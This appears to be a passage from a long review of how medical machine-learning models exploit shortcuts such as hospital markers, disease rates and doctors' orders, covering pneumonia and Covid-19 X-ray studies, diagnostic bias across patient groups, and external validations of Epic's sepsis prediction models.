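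These traces carry a lot of information. Agniel and colleagues, cited by Finlayson and colleagues, found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models with only administrative data and records of staff activity, and no test results, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for models with the full record.

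A model that relies on an order already in the record uses no information from the future, but the hospital may have bought it to warn doctors before they suspect anything. Yang and colleagues show how a late alert can look early. If a doctor orders blood cultures at 9:00, the model raises an alert at 10:00 because of the order, and the record shows sepsis from 16:00, then the alert came six hours before the recorded diagnosis but an hour after the doctor had thought of sepsis. A model like this could have a perfect AUROC without ever identifying a case that doctors didn't already suspect.

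A model that uses doctors' actions as input also depends on those doctors being good. In a constructed example by Yang and colleagues, half of all patients have the condition and the model's only input is whether the doctor took a certain action. One group of doctors acts correctly for 90% of patients and another for 60%. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups learns the average, so it gives a 75% risk to every patient for whom the doctor acted. Its answers are right for 90% of the first group's patients but only 60% of the second's, so it is least accurate where doctors most need help. Both groups take the action equally often, so a hospital that only counted the actions would not detect the problem.

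Testing the model in another hospital will not necessarily expose this. If doctors there order the same tests when they have the same suspicions, the model will score well again. Zech and colleagues similarly noted, using the example of chest drains, that a model that exploits common medical practice may transfer well and still be of little use.

### Why held-back patients do not reveal the problem

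Developers usually choose their test patients at random from the same collection as the training patients, so the two groups differ only by chance in disease rate, scanners and doctors. If developers held back a fifth of the pooled X-rays from hospitals A and B for testing, they would expect 60 pneumonia cases among 200 images from A and 4 among 200 from B. The model that recognises only the hospital would again score 0.76.

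Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but could only guess when the researchers moved the shapes around. It had learned position instead of shape. Both rules give the same answers on the original kind of picture, so testing the network on more of them could not have shown which rule it was using.

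Developers can learn more from held-back data by splitting the results. Separate scores for hospitals A and B would expose the invented model, and Tsue and colleagues recommend this sort of breakdown. They also trained a model on mammograms with the breast removed, leaving only the markers that label the view. It reached an AUROC of 0.691 on the American images, which showed that the markers contained some information about the correct answer.

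Both checks require someone to suspect the right feature. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers learned this only when they looked through the images. So data from a single hospital can contain shortcuts too. Breaking down old records also cannot reveal a disease rate, drug or test that is not in them.

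### What an explanation could reveal

If explanations always matched what the model did, a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, could expose a visible shortcut. X-ray technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Heat maps by Zech and colleagues showed that their network for recognising hospitals was using the tokens. A radiologist who saw that corner highlighted on a pneumonia model's map would know that something was wrong, because there is no lung there.

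Less visible shortcuts would be much harder to catch this way. The same researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. A map shows which regions the model used but not what it responded to there. It might light up over the lungs, where a radiologist hopes to see it, when the model was responding to the way the scanner renders grey. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) also notes that networks can exploit cues that people cannot see.

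An explanation of one patient's score could not reveal a changed disease rate. If the same patient went to the hospital with a 20% disease rate and the one with a 2% rate, the model would receive the same findings and produce the same score and explanation. The explanation would correctly describe the model's calculation in both hospitals, even though the predicted risk would be badly wrong in one of them. A readable model does make the repair easy. In an additive model like the one Caruana's team fitted, an engineer could lower the baseline by about 2.5 log-odds, which is equivalent to the odds correction. But the engineer would have to get the local disease rate from the hospital's patients, because the model doesn't contain it.

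When the relation between an input and the outcome has changed, an explanation helps only a doctor who already knows about the change. Suppose the explanation shows that any detectable troponin adds heavily to the risk. A cardiologist who knows that the laboratory has switched to a more sensitive test can object, but the explanation would not alert a doctor who had not heard about the new test.

Explanations could also show that a model relies on doctors' actions, for instance by listing "lactate test ordered" as the main reason for an alert. But Yang and colleagues prove that even a fully transparent model can't show whether the order reflects a doctor's suspicion or a routine protocol triggered by a change in the patient's condition, because the data and the model can be identical in both cases. Telling the two apart requires finding out how the hospital orders its tests.

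### What theory cannot predict

This theory doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose in a particular hospital. Castro and colleagues note that if nothing limits how the two places differ, performance can be arbitrarily poor. Performance can also improve. Zech and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model trained on carelessly labelled images might score better on clear cases that a doctor had picked and labelled by hand.

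Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula for part of the loss when a model that gives the correct risks in its old hospital is used in a new one. Its extra squared error there, compared with the best possible model, is the average of (model's risk − true local risk)². For the doctors who were right 60% of the time, the model gives 75% where the true risk is 60%, and 25% where it is 40%, so the extra error is 0.15², or 0.0225. To use the formula, a hospital would need to know the true local risks, which it wanted the model to estimate.

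Hospitals usually know the findings of many new patients but not their diagnoses. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no one can determine a model's accuracy from such data without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. In the two-hospital example, the model raised 240 alerts per 1,000 patients in the first hospital and 114 in the second. Two different shifts could produce that drop. If the disease is rarer in the second hospital but looks the same, 16 of the 114 alerts are correct. If fewer patients there have worrying findings, but an alert is as likely to be correct as in the first hospital, two-thirds of the alerts, or 76, are correct.

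Adapting a model to a new hospital can be difficult even when developers have data from both sites. According to *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), labelled data from the old site and unlabelled data from the new one may not be enough to determine which of two features the model should use.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-back cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy in the new setting. On standard image and text collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method uses only the model's scores, so it would give the same estimate for both versions of the second hospital, and that estimate would be wrong for at least one of them. To learn which version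 is true, the hospital has to find out how many of the 114 patients have the disease.

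## Experiments with data from other hospitals and other patients

A hospital's old records contain the diagnoses that a model is supposed to predict, so researchers can run a finished model on past patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data and count the mistakes. This test, called external validation, is fairly quick and puts no patient at risk. Researchers compare its result with that of an internal test, which uses patients from the training hospitals whose records were kept out of training.

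### Pneumonia X-rays from three institutions

When Zech and colleagues published their pneumonia experiments in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for X-rays work on images from hospitals they were not trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from outpatients in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH images, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

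| Training images | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at NIH | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 (internal) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (internal) | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 (internal) | 0.733 (internal) | 0.815 |

The AUC of the network trained on Mount Sinai X-rays fell by 0.085 on NIH X-rays, and that of the network trained on NIH X-rays fell by 0.055 on Mount Sinai X-rays. Both networks had smaller drops on the Indiana X-rays, which chance could explain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

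The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than on test images from each training hospital separately, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733. It scored 0.931 when the researchers pooled the two hospitals' test images, which makes its drop in Indiana look like the biggest of all, but the pooled score is inflated because a network can raise it just by recognising the hospital. The network also did better in Indiana than the two networks each trained on a single hospital. This suggests that varied training data may help, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

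Even a network that scores 0.815 would be hard to use for screening. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network flagged about 2,940 of the 3,807 Indiana images, and only 38 of the flagged images showed pneumonia.

Calibration transferred worst. When predicted risks are accurate, the observed rate rises by 10 percentage points for every 10-point rise in predicted risk, a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network's predicted risks were far too spread out for its new patients, and the NIH network's were far too compressed.

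Zech and colleagues then manipulated the disease rates to see whether a network would exploit them. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
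|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on pooled data from those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell. The total number of pneumonia cases stayed the same, so the rise in the pooled score came from the difference between the hospitals. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because with 39 cases each of those scores could be off by about 0.09 either way. Still, a developer who had seen only the pooled scores would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

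### Covid-19 models in 2020

During the pandemic, developers accidentally created an extreme version of this experiment. In their hurry, they often took all their Covid-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so a model could infer the diagnosis from anything that distinguished the sources.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model to see what it had learned. Their Covid-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, which surprised the researchers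 because a single region seemed a safer source. However, the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different years.

The drop may have occurred simply because the Spanish test was harder, since journal figures probably show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 on it, and also when they used simpler networks.

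DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps to find out what the networks were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. They then tested whether such features affected the predictions by editing the images, which gives stronger evidence than the maps alone. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left/right markers between the two images. The marker from the Covid-19 image raised the model's log-odds of Covid-19 for the healthy patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the Covid-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

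DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason to distrust good results from external validation. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost as well in a new hospital as in the old one. If more men than women have Covid-19 in both hospitals, a network that relies on sex will keep part of its score in the new one. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That conclusion is partly an inference, because they did not measure how much each shortcut that still worked in the new hospital contributed.

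Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed research up to October 2020 on machine learning for Covid-19 X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers. They read the 415 whose titles or abstracts looked relevant and kept the 61 that described their methods well enough to assess. They judged that none of the 61 models was of potential clinical use. Only 13 papers reported external validation, and in one of those the "external" images included the training data.

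Many of the X-ray models had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%, but Roberts and colleagues explain how such figures could be misleading. Some papers used children as the healthy comparison group, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Others used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, with no way to confirm that the patients had Covid-19. The reviewers assessed the papers without running the models, so they showed that the evidence was inadequate but did not establish that every model would have failed.

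Later work suggests that the problem lay more in the data than in the networks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to a single non-medical feature, such as how sharp an image is. If such a network can separate Covid-19 images from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut, though the test cannot detect shortcuts based on features that nobody checked. Sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

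Joseph Janizek, DeGrave's co-author, said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had made little difference, whereas collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". The team advised that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

### Patients whose disease the models miss

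A model can also fail some of the patients in its own hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks to recognise X-rays that showed nothing wrong, then measured how often the networks wrongly labelled patients with a disease as healthy. They used three American X-ray collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in total.

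In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, from a Boston hospital, the networks missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the networks missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the NIH collection, by contrast, they missed disease most often in men and patients over 80. But its test set had only 37 all-clear images from patients over 80, and the NIH admits patients because its doctors are studying their illnesses.

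The groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. A network that was just worse at reading their X-rays would have made more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. Differences in disease rates are one plausible cause. If a group has less disease in the training data, a network may give its members lower scores, and a single threshold for everyone will then miss more of those who are ill.

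Whether this counts as unfair depends partly on the measure. In the invented example below, a network screens 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 600 |
| Ill patients given the all-clear | 30 (30%) | 60 (10%) |
| Healthy patients given the all-clear | 810 | 240 |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 30 / 840 = 4% | 60 / 300 = 20% |

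Illness is three times as likely to be missed in younger patients as in older ones, even though an all-clear is more likely to be correct for a younger patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where all-clears were more reliable for women and for younger patients. They gave priority to missed disease because a hospital that used the network to decide whom to see first would leave the missed patients waiting.

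The true size of the gaps is uncertain because the network was judged against diagnoses that software extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, the missed cases are recorded as healthy, and the network's failures to detect them are not counted as errors.

In *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) examined a widely available intensive care model that uses health records and found problems for Black patients and those with public insurance.

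In dermatology, skin tone changes the image itself. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (2026) lists it among the patient characteristics that influence skin-disease models, and criticises most studies of models that combine several types of data for reporting only an overall score. An overall score can hide a severe problem if few of the test patients have dark skin. Suppose a test set has 950 melanomas on lighter skin and 50 on darker skin, and a model finds 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It finds 880 of the 1,000, so its overall sensitivity is a respectable 88%. Breaking the results down by age or sex would not reveal the problem either.

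### Whether fairness corrections survive a move

Some methods for shrinking such gaps give more weight to neglected groups during training, and others penalise a network whose internal features reveal a patient's group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether the improvement lasts when a model is used at a different hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis (four), the way of grouping patients (four) and the training method (six), and tested them on collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States.

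With ordinary training, the share of ill patients whom a network missed differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The team also found gaps by age and sex in models for skin and eye images. They then froze each X-ray network except for its last step, which they retrained to predict the patient's age, sex or race. The networks that predicted these best tended to have the largest gaps between groups. For the all-clear, the correlation across networks was 0.82 for age. This is consistent with the networks using age as a shortcut but doesn't prove it, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use for the diagnosis.

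The corrections worked in Boston. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some corrected networks closed it with almost no loss in AUROC. But for the all-clear, networks with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration error between groups.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared how the networks ranked on data from Boston and on data from elsewhere. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the fairness gaps in the two settings had a correlation of 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair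 elsewhere.

Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one, so in half the cases a fairness result from the training hospital was a poor or misleading guide to fairness elsewhere. The networks that stayed fairest were often those whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. Developers can select for this property without data from the new hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that training on altered copies of the images is one way to reduce this information. But a hospital that wants to know how a model treats its own patients still has to measure the results for each group.

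### Predictions from staff activity alone

In the X-ray experiments, networks used image features unrelated to disease, and models built on health records can similarly use the behaviour of staff. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of this, covered 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018.

The researchers trained networks on each patient's demographic and admission details and on the items the hospital billed for on the first day. For a patient with a suspected heart attack, the bill might list two troponin tests, a chest X-ray and an aspirin tablet. The bill doesn't include the test results. The researchers compared their networks with published models that had used the full record, including test results, vital signs and doctors' notes.

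| Outcome | AUROC, admission details and bills | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this close, and the billing networks did have disadvantages. A patient who arrived at 11:30 at night contributed only half an hour of data, compared with 24 hours in the full-record models. The full-record models had also been tuned to two particular hospitals. But they made fewer than half as many ranking errors for deaths, 5 rather than 11 in every 100 pairs of patients. The two sets of models used different patients, so the comparison is only approximate.

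The researchers think many models based on patient records mainly pick up what doctors already suspect. In an earlier study they cite, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients whose count was normal but had been taken at an unusual time. A blood test in the middle of the night meant that somebody had been worried enough to order it.

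This does not prove that the full-record models work the same way. Bills and blood results may contain much of the same information, and a model that reaches 0.95 could be relying mainly on the blood results. The study does provide a benchmark. If a developer's model does no better than one that uses only bills, there is little reason to think it gives doctors any new information.

The study is also relevant to moving a model between hospitals, because a troponin order is informative where doctors order the test on suspicion and nearly uninformative where everybody with chest pain gets it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues saw an effect of context within their own data. A network trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than one trained on all patients, although it had far fewer examples.

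### Larger models and more varied data

The pneumonia and Covid-19 experiments used networks with about seven million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a much larger network trained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. Some foundation models are trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. One might expect the training data of foundation models to cover enough scanners, hospitals and patients to prevent the older failures.

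The evidence so far on differences between patients is discouraging. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one such model on the Boston X-rays. The rate at which it gave ill patients the all-clear differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance is not a plausible explanation. As in the 2021 study of missed disease, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Although the model's overall score was expert-level, its gap was of the same order as that of the older networks.

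Combining collections had not solved the problem for smaller networks either. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained on all three collections together, the average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.805 to 0.835 when they trained on each one separately. Part of that gain may come from the shorter list of diagnoses that all three collections shared. The combined network was still most likely to miss disease in women and in patients under 20.

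Performance losses between hospitals can be modest. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models that judge the aggressiveness of prostate cancer, using 5,478 MRI studies from 13 European centres. Each model learned from scans from a single manufacturer or scanning protocol, and lost 0.05 of AUROC on average when applied to scans from another. The NIH pneumonia network lost about as much at Mount Sinai in 2018. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the European result gives no sign that the problem has gone away. The test also does not show what training on all the manufacturers at once would achieve.

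The clearest example of a model that held up is still the pneumonia network trained on data with equal disease rates across hospitals, which scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. Its training set was better balanced than the others but no larger. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes another way to improve a training set, using software to flag suspect images for a person to check before training starts. A larger training set helps if it breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis, but it can make the model worse if it strengthens that link.

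Nobody knows how often newer models stay accurate on data from other hospitals and patients, because many developers never test this. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) rates a series of studies as a high concern for this reason. Several report very high accuracy on public images but no results from an outside hospital or for separate groups of patients.

### Lower scores and harm to patients

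A model's AUROC can fall without anyone being hurt. The Covid-19 models, for example, failed badly but probably harmed few people, if any. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

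Even when a hospital uses a model, the model's errors affect patients only through what the staff do. A radiologist may spot pneumonia that the network missed, or may trust the negative result and stop looking. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a subtler case. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why. Old records can't show how often this happens, because the doctors who wrote them had never seen the model's score.

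## Models in use: sepsis alerts, eye screening and care allocation

Once a hospital switches a model on, staff see its scores and can act on them, so researchers can study what old records leave out. They have done this most thoroughly for sepsis. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Many get one from Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Epic's sepsis model may be the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare.

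### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, the readable type of model that the pneumonia team chose, trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The model scores each patient's record from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital decides which score triggers an alert. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

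Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by 2021. That year, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
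| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in nearly one hospitalisation in five. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. These figures overstate the benefit, because most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 of them received antibiotics late, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

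Epic disputed the study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that each hospital should tune the model before relying on it. It also pointed out that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

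### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers have to define it from the patient's record. Epic had trained the model on stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored any score that came after a patient had met those criteria.

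Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic's timing also meant that the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis differently, and he thought Epic's definition was of little clinical use.

Later evidence supports this account of the disagreement. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, as billing departments do, and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. That is the top of Epic's range, so an outside hospital could reproduce the company's figure with a similar definition.

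In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then measured how much the timing mattered. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they changed only the cut-off after which they ignored the model's scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
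| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers excluded scores generated after those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors' actions, which is the problem that Yang and colleagues described in theory.

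Some of the drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So sepsis is hard to predict before anyone suspects it, and Epic's model added to the problem by relying on signs that clinicians already suspected it, such as antibiotics.

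Hospitals also have older sepsis checklists that count signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. Becker's Hospital Review describes a comparison on data from 2019 and 2020 in which Epic's model missed a higher share of true cases than these checklists and gave alerts later. The model was more accurate than the checklists only at its highest thresholds.

### Variation between hospitals

The model might have done unusually badly at Michigan. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals, all in one network, found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, both about 12%. In the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%,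 both AUROCs were 0.72.

A higher disease rate does not by itself lower an AUROC. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have very sick patients without it, whose fast heart rates and abnormal blood tests resemble those of sepsis patients. If so, the model helped least in the hospitals with the most sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below Epic's range. The analysis included 922,754 hospitalisations, but the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so the pooled figure is less reliable than a sample of that size would normally make it. It is also a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital,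 because nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance.

Among Epic's other models, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the index of general deterioration, close to the 0.80 or so that Epic had reported. The end-of-life model scored 0.76, compared with a reported 0.89, and the model for missed appointments scored about 0.62, compared with a reported 0.77. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of these studies had tested first-generation models, and that hospitals could now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

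### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which means the training software builds a small decision tree, then repeatedly adds trees to correct the remaining errors. The score combines the output of all the trees. A doctor could read any one tree, but could not follow how all of them together combine the model's 66 inputs.

Epic also changed how the model is trained. It fixes the structure and inputs, and each hospital then trains the model on its own patient records, ideally covering at least 35,000 past encounters. The model is now trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. In electronic records, an infection counts as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics.

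In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 in live use through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Because each system would choose its own alert threshold, they compared the systems at the threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
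|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For correct alerts, the median warning before such an order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

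A hospital would still have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% figure looks better than it is because the test left out some sepsis cases. Version 2 is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70% and none of the excluded cases, it catches 42% of the total.

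### Why 0.63 and 0.92 are not directly comparable

Comparing the 2021 Michigan result with the best 2026 result exaggerates the improvement. In the 2026 study, version 1 reached 0.84 at one site, which is higher than version 2 reached in Michigan. Some of the difference between the 2021 and 2026 results comes from the patients. The 2021 study covered people in hospital, whereas the 2026 study also included emergency visits that ended within hours, and a model can easily rank somebody with a sprained ankle as lower risk than somebody with pneumonia.

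Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. About two-thirds were emergency visits without an admission. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

The same study compared one model's scores for the same patients against different definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A model's AUROC for sepsis therefore means little unless the developer also states the definition used.

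Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that version 2 did not depend on treatment having started. This holds for antibiotics and blood cultures, whose removal made little or no difference, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Version 2 may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though far less than version 1 did.

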